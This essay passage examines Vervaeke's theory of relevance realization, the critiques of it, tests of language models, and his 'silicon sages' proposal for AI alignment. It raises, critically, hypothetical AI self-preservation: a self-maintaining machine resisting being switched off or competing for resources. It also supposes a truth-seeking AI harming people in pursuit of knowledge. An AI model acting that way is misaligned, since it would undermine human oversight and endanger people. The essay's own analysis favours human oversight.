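The same paper makes a separate argument about goals. What is relevant to an agent depends on what helps or hinders its goals. Organisms have their own goals because they have to keep themselves alive, while algorithms get theirs from people. Even in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward, a designer decides what earns the reward. The authors therefore conclude that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance.

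The argument about frames could fail while the argument about goals holds, and vice versa. A program might be able to frame new problems without anything mattering to it. Showing that a self-maintaining machine had its own goals would not be enough to show that it could frame its problems.

### Where the regress stops

The first premise is plausible, but an agent can do without the list if it has a way of responding to whatever turns up. English has a fixed set of 26 letters, yet nobody could list everything people will write with them. A language model likewise has a fixed set of word fragments and a fixed procedure for combining them, but this doesn't restrict it to describing a preset list of problems or features. The second premise therefore seems to conflate the frame of a program's code with the frame of the problem it is working on. Human eyes also have a limited set of receptors,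 but people can still see a chair as a ladder.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that living things, unlike programs, also change the parts they work with. A lineage can evolve a new kind of sense organ over many generations, but no person grows a new sense to solve a problem at work, and the argument is meant to explain how a person frames problems.

The regress has to stop somewhere in organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain that countless generations of trial and error have built the bacterium's responses into it, and they count this as basic relevance realization. The bacterium does not choose a frame by comparing it with others. If selection can end the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why training could not end it for a neural network. The objection that people set the targets of training belongs to the argument about goals, and it gives no reason to think that a trained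 network must fail at framing.

Heylighen draws this parallel in detail. He uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for a mechanism inside an organism that does the work of natural selection in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. He also regards reinforcement learning as vicarious selection, in which success strengthens some responses and failure weakens others.

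Heylighen agrees with Vervaeke that an intelligence in the real world has to find what is relevant, and he thinks values make this possible by directing attention to some things and away from others. A language model choosing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^2000 possible answers. It avoids searching through them by going straight to continuations that are plausible in the context, which it has learned to do from texts by people with values. On this account, language models have no inherent values but sidestep the frame problem by using preferences acquired from humans. Heylighen therefore accepts much of the argument about goals, but still describes a computation that can cope with relevance.

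Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a procedure can list, contains true statements that it cannot prove. They suggest that if even mathematics can't be completely formalized, it shouldn't surprise us that the world can't be either. This is an analogy and not a proof, because Gödel's result applies to precisely defined systems of axioms, not to natural environments such as forests. The analogy also doesn't favour organisms over machines. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that every limited being leaves something out of its picture of the world. Since animals get by with incomplete models, a program might too.

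Researchers also disagree about whether computers can simulate life. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that living systems are not computable, but Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that a standard formalism for computation can simulate Rosen's own model of an organism. Jaeger and colleagues accept that computability is not the issue, but reply that a simulation only repeats calculations, while the parts of a cell physically build one another. This difference matters for a cell, since a simulated cell makes no proteins, but it is less clear that it matters for thinking. A simulated calculator still gives the right sum, and framing a problem may be like adding, in that simulating the process produces the same result.

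### What imitation leaves open

Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can imitate relevance realization, at least superficially. This makes their claim that algorithms cannot realize relevance hard to test, because they can call it imitation whenever a program finds what matters in a new situation. If no behaviour could count against the claim, then it is about what a system is and gives engineers no reason to expect a limit on what the system can do.

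Some of their statements do commit them to a limit, however. They write that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules have not precoded, explicitly or implicitly, and they call the hope of purely algorithmic systems that "think and act like human beings" a pipe dream. People can observe how a system acts, so a program that reframed unfamiliar, ill-defined problems as well as people do, across many fields and without help, would count heavily against the part of the claim about acting. They could reply that the program's abilities were implicitly precoded, but if everything a network can learn to do counts as implicitly precoded, the premise no longer rules anything out.

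The paper also raises a question about Vervaeke's consistency. It calls his earlier economic account of relevance, in which opposed processes allocate scarce resources, thoroughly computationalist. Its stated aim is to ground that account in biology and extend it to organisms without minds, not to oppose it.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The trade-offs describe how an agent adjusts what it attends to, and autopoiesis gives it a reason to attend to anything. Vervaeke can also still hope for artificial autopoiesis, because the paper defines machines as algorithms and the devices that run them. An artificial cell that manufactured itself would not be a machine by that definition.

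The 2013 claim about software agents is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper. If algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance, a software agent cannot solve it by implementing a mechanism. Vervaeke would also have to revise his 2023 view that GPT-4 both imitated relevance realization and implemented some of it, because only the imitation is compatible with the 2024 paper. He could make his views consistent by dropping the claim that framing is beyond algorithms and keeping the claim that relevance needs something that cares. This would preserve what he said in 2023 and lose little that his theory needs. Jaeger seems unlikely to make the same change. In *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, Middlebrooks interviews Jaeger on the view that living beings must regenerate themselves and judge what is important in order to go on living, and that AI "does not and cannot".

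### Levin's continuum

Levin, of Tufts University, rejects the sharp line between life and machines. He told Vervaeke and colleagues that he doesn't find life a very interesting or discrete category. He prefers to ask how large a goal a system can pursue, in space and time. A bacterium might be concerned with the sugar within a few micrometres over the next few minutes, while a person can worry about world peace a century after their death. Levin places both on a continuum and sees no reason to limit it to living things.

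Levin thinks that calling something intelligent is a claim about how best to interact with it. Someone moving a pile of sand needs to know whether to bring a spoon or a bulldozer, not whether the pile is officially a heap. Similarly, rewiring works on a simple machine, training on an animal, and conversation on a person. Experiments can show which tools work, so Levin thinks nobody should dismiss the idea of intelligent cells or machines beforehand as a category error.

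Levin illustrates the point in his March 2025 essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, by joking that you should never hire an orthopedic surgeon who doesn't think your body is a mechanical machine, or a psychotherapist who does. He complains that people who insist living things are not machines often fail to say whether they mean twentieth-century machines, today's machines, or anything engineers could ever build. They also have trouble with beings that are partly natural and partly engineered.

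Jaeger and colleagues define "machine", so the first complaint does not apply to them. Hybrids are harder for their view to handle. If engineers replaced a living brain bit by bit with computer chips that did the same work, they would have to say at what point the brain stopped realizing relevance, or accept that it stopped gradually.

Vervaeke replied to Levin that differences of degree can eventually become differences of kind, and that life brings a significant change in capacity. This is compatible with a continuum, but it then takes evidence to show where the change occurs and what a system that hasn't reached it cannot do. Levin's approach also has a gap, because finding that conversation works well on a chatbot shows how to use it but not whether anything matters to it.

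### Tests of picking out what matters

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* tested language models on the frame problem. Each model played a city guide and received ten facts, among them an old café, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected a visitor's route to the library and which it could ignore, and then suggest a route. It was then told that construction had closed the path near the café and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

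Thirteen models each took the test five times, with a maximum score of 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Much smaller open models scored between 0 and 28. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, and no people took the test for comparison.

The task is open-ended, since the models had no map and no route could be correct. But it hardly tests the frame problem, which is how to ignore most things without checking them, because anyone can check ten facts one by one. The high scores show that models could sort a short list sensibly in 2025.

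R3CON, the document-reading system from *Realize What Matters*, handles far more material. It summarizes documents repeatedly, guided by the question, and chooses how to organize what it finds, for example as a table or a graph. On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions can draw on hundreds of documents, it answered 70.6% correctly, against 50.8% for the best competing system using the same language model. On Loong, which tests several kinds of reasoning across documents, the figures were 37.4% and 29.0%.

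Theologitis and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. Without the summaries that extract relevant material, accuracy fell to 52.6% on CorpusQA and 24.0% on Loong. Removing the organizing step lowered it less, to 63.2% and 33.0%. R3CON's lead on Loong was largest on questions that required chaining or grouping evidence, at 8 to 9 percentage points, and was about 2 points on questions that required finding a single fact. So the gain came mainly from working out what was relevant, and it was greatest where relevance was hard to judge from one document alone.

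This is good evidence that an algorithm can revise its judgment of relevance as it learns more. Theologitis and colleagues cite Jaeger and colleagues for the principle that relevance emerges through interaction, and then implement it in software. But R3CON had to find relevant evidence within a problem that someone else had framed. The questions were supplied, and a grader could check the answers. The Dracula question, for example, already distinguished deaths on the voyage to England from deaths during the vampire's stay there, and R3CON sorted the deaths the same way.

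Choosing which experiments to run would come closer to an ill-defined problem, because nobody can list all the experiments worth trying. A test could give an AI model and human experts the same open-ended research tasks and the same limited computing power, then compare how much each found out. Trying everything would waste the computing power, so doing well would depend on recognizing which experiments are worth running.

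If the model did better than the experts, this would challenge the claim that algorithms cannot frame problems for themselves more strongly than either the library route or R3CON does. Vervaeke could say that the model's judgment came from the work of the many scientists in its training data, but the model would still have applied that judgment to new cases. If people chose the tasks, the test would leave out the earlier step of noticing that something is a problem worth working on. It also would not address the argument about goals, since a system could choose experiments very well without caring how they turned out.

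## Aligning AI by cultivating wisdom

Vervaeke thinks people should raise machines that care about the truth instead of programming human values into them. This is his answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get powerful AI systems to act in ways that are good for people. He and two colleagues from the Vervaeke Foundation set it out in April 2023 in a nearly two-hour video essay, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*.

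Shawn Coyne, founder of the publishing company Story Grid, told Vervaeke that the essay was important but too academic, and offered to rewrite it for general readers. They announced *Mentoring the Machines*, a book in four parts due monthly from August to November 2023: *Orientation*, *Origins*, *Thresholds* and *Alignment*. *Orientation*, which is 114 pages long, came out at the end of July. *Origins* traces AI back to a human urge to crack codes, which led to the atomic bomb and the discovery of DNA's structure before a small group met in the summer of 1956 to work on the code of the mind.

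Coyne was still writing *Thresholds* in early 2024, when he and Vervaeke appeared on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, Into the Impossible. Open Library's record for *Thresholds* dates from 18 July 2023, before even *Orientation* was out, so it shows only that Story Grid planned the book. Neither *Thresholds* nor *Alignment* appears to have come out since. *Alignment* was to contain the authors' recommendations, so readers have to reconstruct the argument from talks and interviews. Vervaeke summarizes it at length in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a conversation from early 2024 with the philosopher D. C. Schindler and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau.

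### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Vervaeke uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve many kinds of problems. Most people develop it without trying, as long as they grow up with enough food, no serious trauma and other people to talk to. But intelligence works by ignoring most things, so it sometimes ignores something important. A doctor who recognizes a common illness at a glance will occasionally miss a rare one that looks the same. Vervaeke calls such mistakes self-deception, a term he uses for honest oversights as well as wishful thinking.

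For Vervaeke, rationality is intelligence applied to itself to detect and correct self-deception. It requires logic and also caring about the truth, because a person who doesn't care whether a belief is true has no reason to look for the mistake. In his 2025 lecture, he described the core of rationality as "caring about how you care".

Vervaeke calls people wise when they see through illusions and find what matters most in complicated, new and ill-defined situations. Good intentions are rarely enough. As he told Keating, knowing that you should stop smoking is largely useless, because the mind reorganizes itself around any single attempt to change it. Cultures have therefore developed what he calls ecologies of practices, sets of exercises that make up for each other's weaknesses. Religions used to maintain most of these ecologies, and many people who have left religion have found no replacement.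 Vervaeke's students hold up their phones when he asks where they go for information, but nobody answers when he asks where they go for wisdom.

Vervaeke says intelligence accounts for perhaps 30% of the differences between people in rationality, and for less of the differences in wisdom. But 30% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, which is higher than the average correlation between two mental tests. Vervaeke and Ferraro took the correlations between tests as a sign of one underlying ability, so Vervaeke can't use a correlation of 0.55 to show that intelligence and rationality have little to do with each other. His argument about AI requires only that many intelligent people reason badly, which is compatible with that correlation.

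### From truth to humility

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence brings self-deception with it, and making a system more intelligent doesn't make it rational.
2. To be rational, a system must care about the truth on its own account, which Vervaeke thinks only something that maintains itself can do.
3. A system that cares about the truth will discover how little it knows, however powerful it is, and become humble.
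4. Humility and care together lead it to treat others well.
5. We should therefore raise machines that care about the truth, and not try to code our values into them.

Bill Benzon's notes on the video essay, *an interesting video about implications* (2023), quote the advice: "Don't try and code into them rules and values." Vervaeke wanted people to ask what it would mean for the machines themselves to flourish. He told Schindler and Pageau that we should align machines to God and then stop worrying about how they will treat us. He was speaking non-theistically and meant that machines should care as much as they can about what is true, good and beautiful.

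He calls such machines "silicon sages". Pageau had warned that people tend to worship what they make, which gives power to whoever controls it. His daughter's school had forwarded a Quebec government survey asking students whether they would confide in an AI counsellor, on the grounds that it would lack human prejudices. Vervaeke shares Pageau's worry and chose the word "sage" for that reason. Unlike a god, who stands above our community, a sage can belong to it and is humble before the same things we are. He compares silicon sages to students of his who have surpassed him and come back to help.

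Vervaeke sees three ways this could turn out. The machines might become enlightened and help us do the same. They might fail, in which case we would learn what is special about human beings. Or, least likely in his view, they might become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He leaves out the case that worries most people who work on alignment, in which the machines become very good at correcting their own beliefs and still don't care what happens to us.

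### Thresholds as choices

Vervaeke refuses to predict when any of this might happen. He thinks most AI forecasts follow a single variable along a curve, and that people are bad at judging exponential curves. He prefers to talk about thresholds, points at which people have to choose. One such choice is whether to make AI systems genuinely self-correcting. Without self-correction, increasingly powerful systems will be indifferent both to the truth and to us. But he thinks self-correction would require giving them bodies and needs, which would be very expensive and raise new ethical questions.

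We would also need many such machines, partly because no single one could get every trade-off right. Following Hegel, Vervaeke also thinks that agents acquire standards by recognizing one another as agents and correcting one another, so the machines would need a culture.

He expects financial pressure to push developers towards this choice, because irrational behaviour will become more expensive as systems grow more powerful, and investors will want machines that correct themselves. But the machines will need examples of wisdom to learn from, and wise people are much rarer than intelligent ones. Developers would therefore have to become wiser themselves, and the rest of us would have to put much more wisdom on the internet.

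Investors want fewer expensive mistakes but have no particular reason to care how a system avoids them, which is the weak point in this argument. If ordinary training can make a system more reliable, they will choose that over giving it a body.

### Truthfulness without needs

In early 2024 Vervaeke complained that language models confabulate and don't care that they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has since measured something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

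These were all leading models, so the results support Vervaeke's claim that a capable system can still be careless about the truth. They give much less support to his claim that only a system with needs of its own can do better. Neither Gemini 4 Argon nor GPT-6.2 Astra has a body, so the difference between them must have another cause, which could be training. An exam that rewards right answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones teaches students to guess, and developers can make or avoid the same mistake when they train a model.

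A model can have a low guessing rate without being well calibrated, that is, as confident as the evidence warrants. About 80% of the statements a well-calibrated system makes with 80% confidence are true. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a guessing rate of zero and be useless. Vervaeke could also object that declining to answer a quiz question is very different from noticing that you have misunderstood a problem. Both points are fair, but knowing when to say "I don't know" is still part of what he means by rationality, and a system without needs can evidently learn to do it.

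Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, treat wisdom itself as something engineers might build in this way. They describe it as a set of strategies for handling intractable problems and "metacognitive" strategies for managing those strategies, such as intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. On this view, an AI system is humble if it responds to the limits of its knowledge as a humble person would, even if we haven't settled whether it cares.

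One of their co-authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has gone further in separating truth from caring. In 2025 he and other colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes, assign probabilities to them and use them to answer questions. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely their proposed actions are to cause harm. Vervaeke wants a machine to care about the truth so that it will behave well, whereas Bengio wants truthful predictions from a machine that has no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone.

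Removing goals would get rid of wishful thinking but not oversights. Suppose a Scientist AI gives one suspect a 70% chance of being the murderer and another 30%, when the murderer is someone it never considered. Its probabilities are free of wishful thinking but still badly wrong. Vervaeke's theory is about this kind of failure, and he could fairly ask how a system with no stake in the answer would come to look for a third suspect. But caring about the answer doesn't guarantee that either, since devoted detectives also overlook suspects. Nothing stops somebody from connecting a Scientist AI to a system that does have goals, so the proposal also depends on people choosing not to.

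### Does caring about truth lead to caring about people?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might have no goal except making more paperclips. Vervaeke can accept this, since he also thinks that intelligence alone leaves a machine indifferent. His argument depends instead on whether a machine could care deeply about the truth and not at all about people.

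It seems possible to pursue knowledge in ways that harm people. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to record the disease's effects. Similarly, a machine that loved physics might try to use all of Canada's land for a particle detector.

When Pageau raised a related doubt, Vervaeke replied that rationality can't grow without care and humility growing too. He said that if we can imagine machines far better than us at solving problems, we should also be able to imagine them being far better at caring. He pointed to Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, who adapted to whomever they were talking to and seemed to want to help. But people call these men sages partly because they were good to others. A cruel person with equally deep insight would not be on the list, so the list can't show that insight makes people kind.

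Vervaeke also says the machines should care about the good as well as the truth. That would solve the problem, but it builds in concern for others from the start, when the argument was supposed to show how that concern would develop. A truth-seeking machine might discover moral truths, but it might then know that cruelty is wrong in the way a smoker knows that smoking is harmful, and Vervaeke himself says that kind of knowledge achieves little.

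The argument that humility leads to kindness has a similar gap. A machine's abilities might be tiny relative to the complexity of reality and still far exceed ours, so humility about its place in reality might not make it kind to us. Humility would be more useful if it led the machine to doubt its own values, since it would then have a reason to let people correct it, but only if it also thought they were more likely to be right than it was.

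David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as Davidad, has a proposal that avoids some of this. In 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* introduced his "Bodhitropic Alignment", in which people, and increasingly AI systems themselves, would design AI to cultivate wisdom. The proposal clearly resembles silicon sages, but Dalrymple makes helping all beings an explicit aim, with care that extends to more and more beings, so he relies less on love of truth to produce that care.

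### Raising a machine like a child

Vervaeke says we have two options, programming AI or mentoring it. He expects hard-wired rules to fail once machines can change themselves as thoroughly as people do. We already mentor children, who also grow beyond our control, and he admitted to Keating that there are "no guarantees" with them.

Pageau objected that a child comes out of our nature and is not something we make. Schindler drew the same distinction, saying that living things pass on a unity they already have, while a maker puts parts together. Vervaeke replied that we make our children too, both biologically and culturally. He added that building something doesn't make it fake, since an aeroplane really flies. He also suspected Schindler of assuming some secret ingredient in life. Since a person is already a society of billions of living things, he saw no reason in principle why engineers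 couldn't produce that kind of unity.

These are good replies to the claim that a manufactured thing could never be alive, but they don't show that it would respond to an upbringing as a child does. Babies are born ready to become attached to people, copy them and mind their disapproval, and parents rely on this. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk, even though she was far more closely related to humans than any machine will be. Engineers could try to give a machine a baby's social instincts, but they would then be designing its values, which is what mentoring was supposed to replace.

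A machine that has to maintain itself could also compete with us for energy and spare parts, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Vervaeke accepts that giving AI systems robotic bodies would make the alignment problem worse by orders of magnitude. His proposal would therefore make the machines more dangerous in the hope that they later learn to be good.

Mistakes would also be harder to undo. Today a company can withdraw a bad model without worrying much about the model. But if a machine can flourish, it can presumably also suffer, and developers might wrong it by deleting or retraining it. Unlike a badly raised child, a badly raised machine could also be copied a million times. Vervaeke's community of machines that correct one another would help, provided they didn't all have the same upbringing.

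### Who would do the mentoring

Coyne and Vervaeke don't trust governments or companies with the job, because they think both have incentives to act against the interests of humanity as a whole. They look to the commons, by which they mean the part of life that nobody owns, where neighbours keep an eye on each other's children and help out in a snowstorm. Coyne compares the arrival of AI to someone new moving into the street. You say hello, explain how things work and ask what they think. (Vervaeke adds that the garbage goes out on Wednesday.)

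Pageau thought companies were already building AI out of greed. They rush because they are afraid of losing to each other, and Elon Musk called AI extremely dangerous and then built his own. Vervaeke largely agreed but said that people inside the companies, whom he couldn't name, were listening to him. He also pointed out that fear of nuclear weapons had led countries to restrain themselves. Schindler answered that countries had gone on building more destructive weapons, and Vervaeke cited the treaties that reduced the number of weapons.

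However, neighbours don't own data centres, and the investors Vervaeke expects to demand self-correcting machines belong to the market. The commons has more influence over the danger Schindler found most urgent, that people would adapt to the machines and pick up heartless habits from them. Vervaeke agreed that this could happen but denied that it was inevitable. People can resist it, without anyone's permission, in how they raise their children and treat each other.

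For now companies do the training, and at least one already does something that resembles mentoring. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explains to the model why it should act in certain ways instead of only telling it what to do. This is neither hard-wiring nor raising a child, so Vervaeke's two options aren't the only ones. But the constitution generally puts human oversight first because the model's values may be flawed, whereas Vervaeke would have us align the machines to the truth and stop worrying about how they treat us.

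Vervaeke's own account of self-deception is a good reason to side with Anthropic here. An agent can't easily see what it has ignored, and a machine with slightly wrong values might examine them sincerely and find nothing amiss, so somebody else has to be able to check. Mentoring is compatible with such oversight, as when parents explain to a four-year-old why the road is dangerous but still hold the child's hand. Vervaeke would need to add a way of telling when a machine is ready to do without it.
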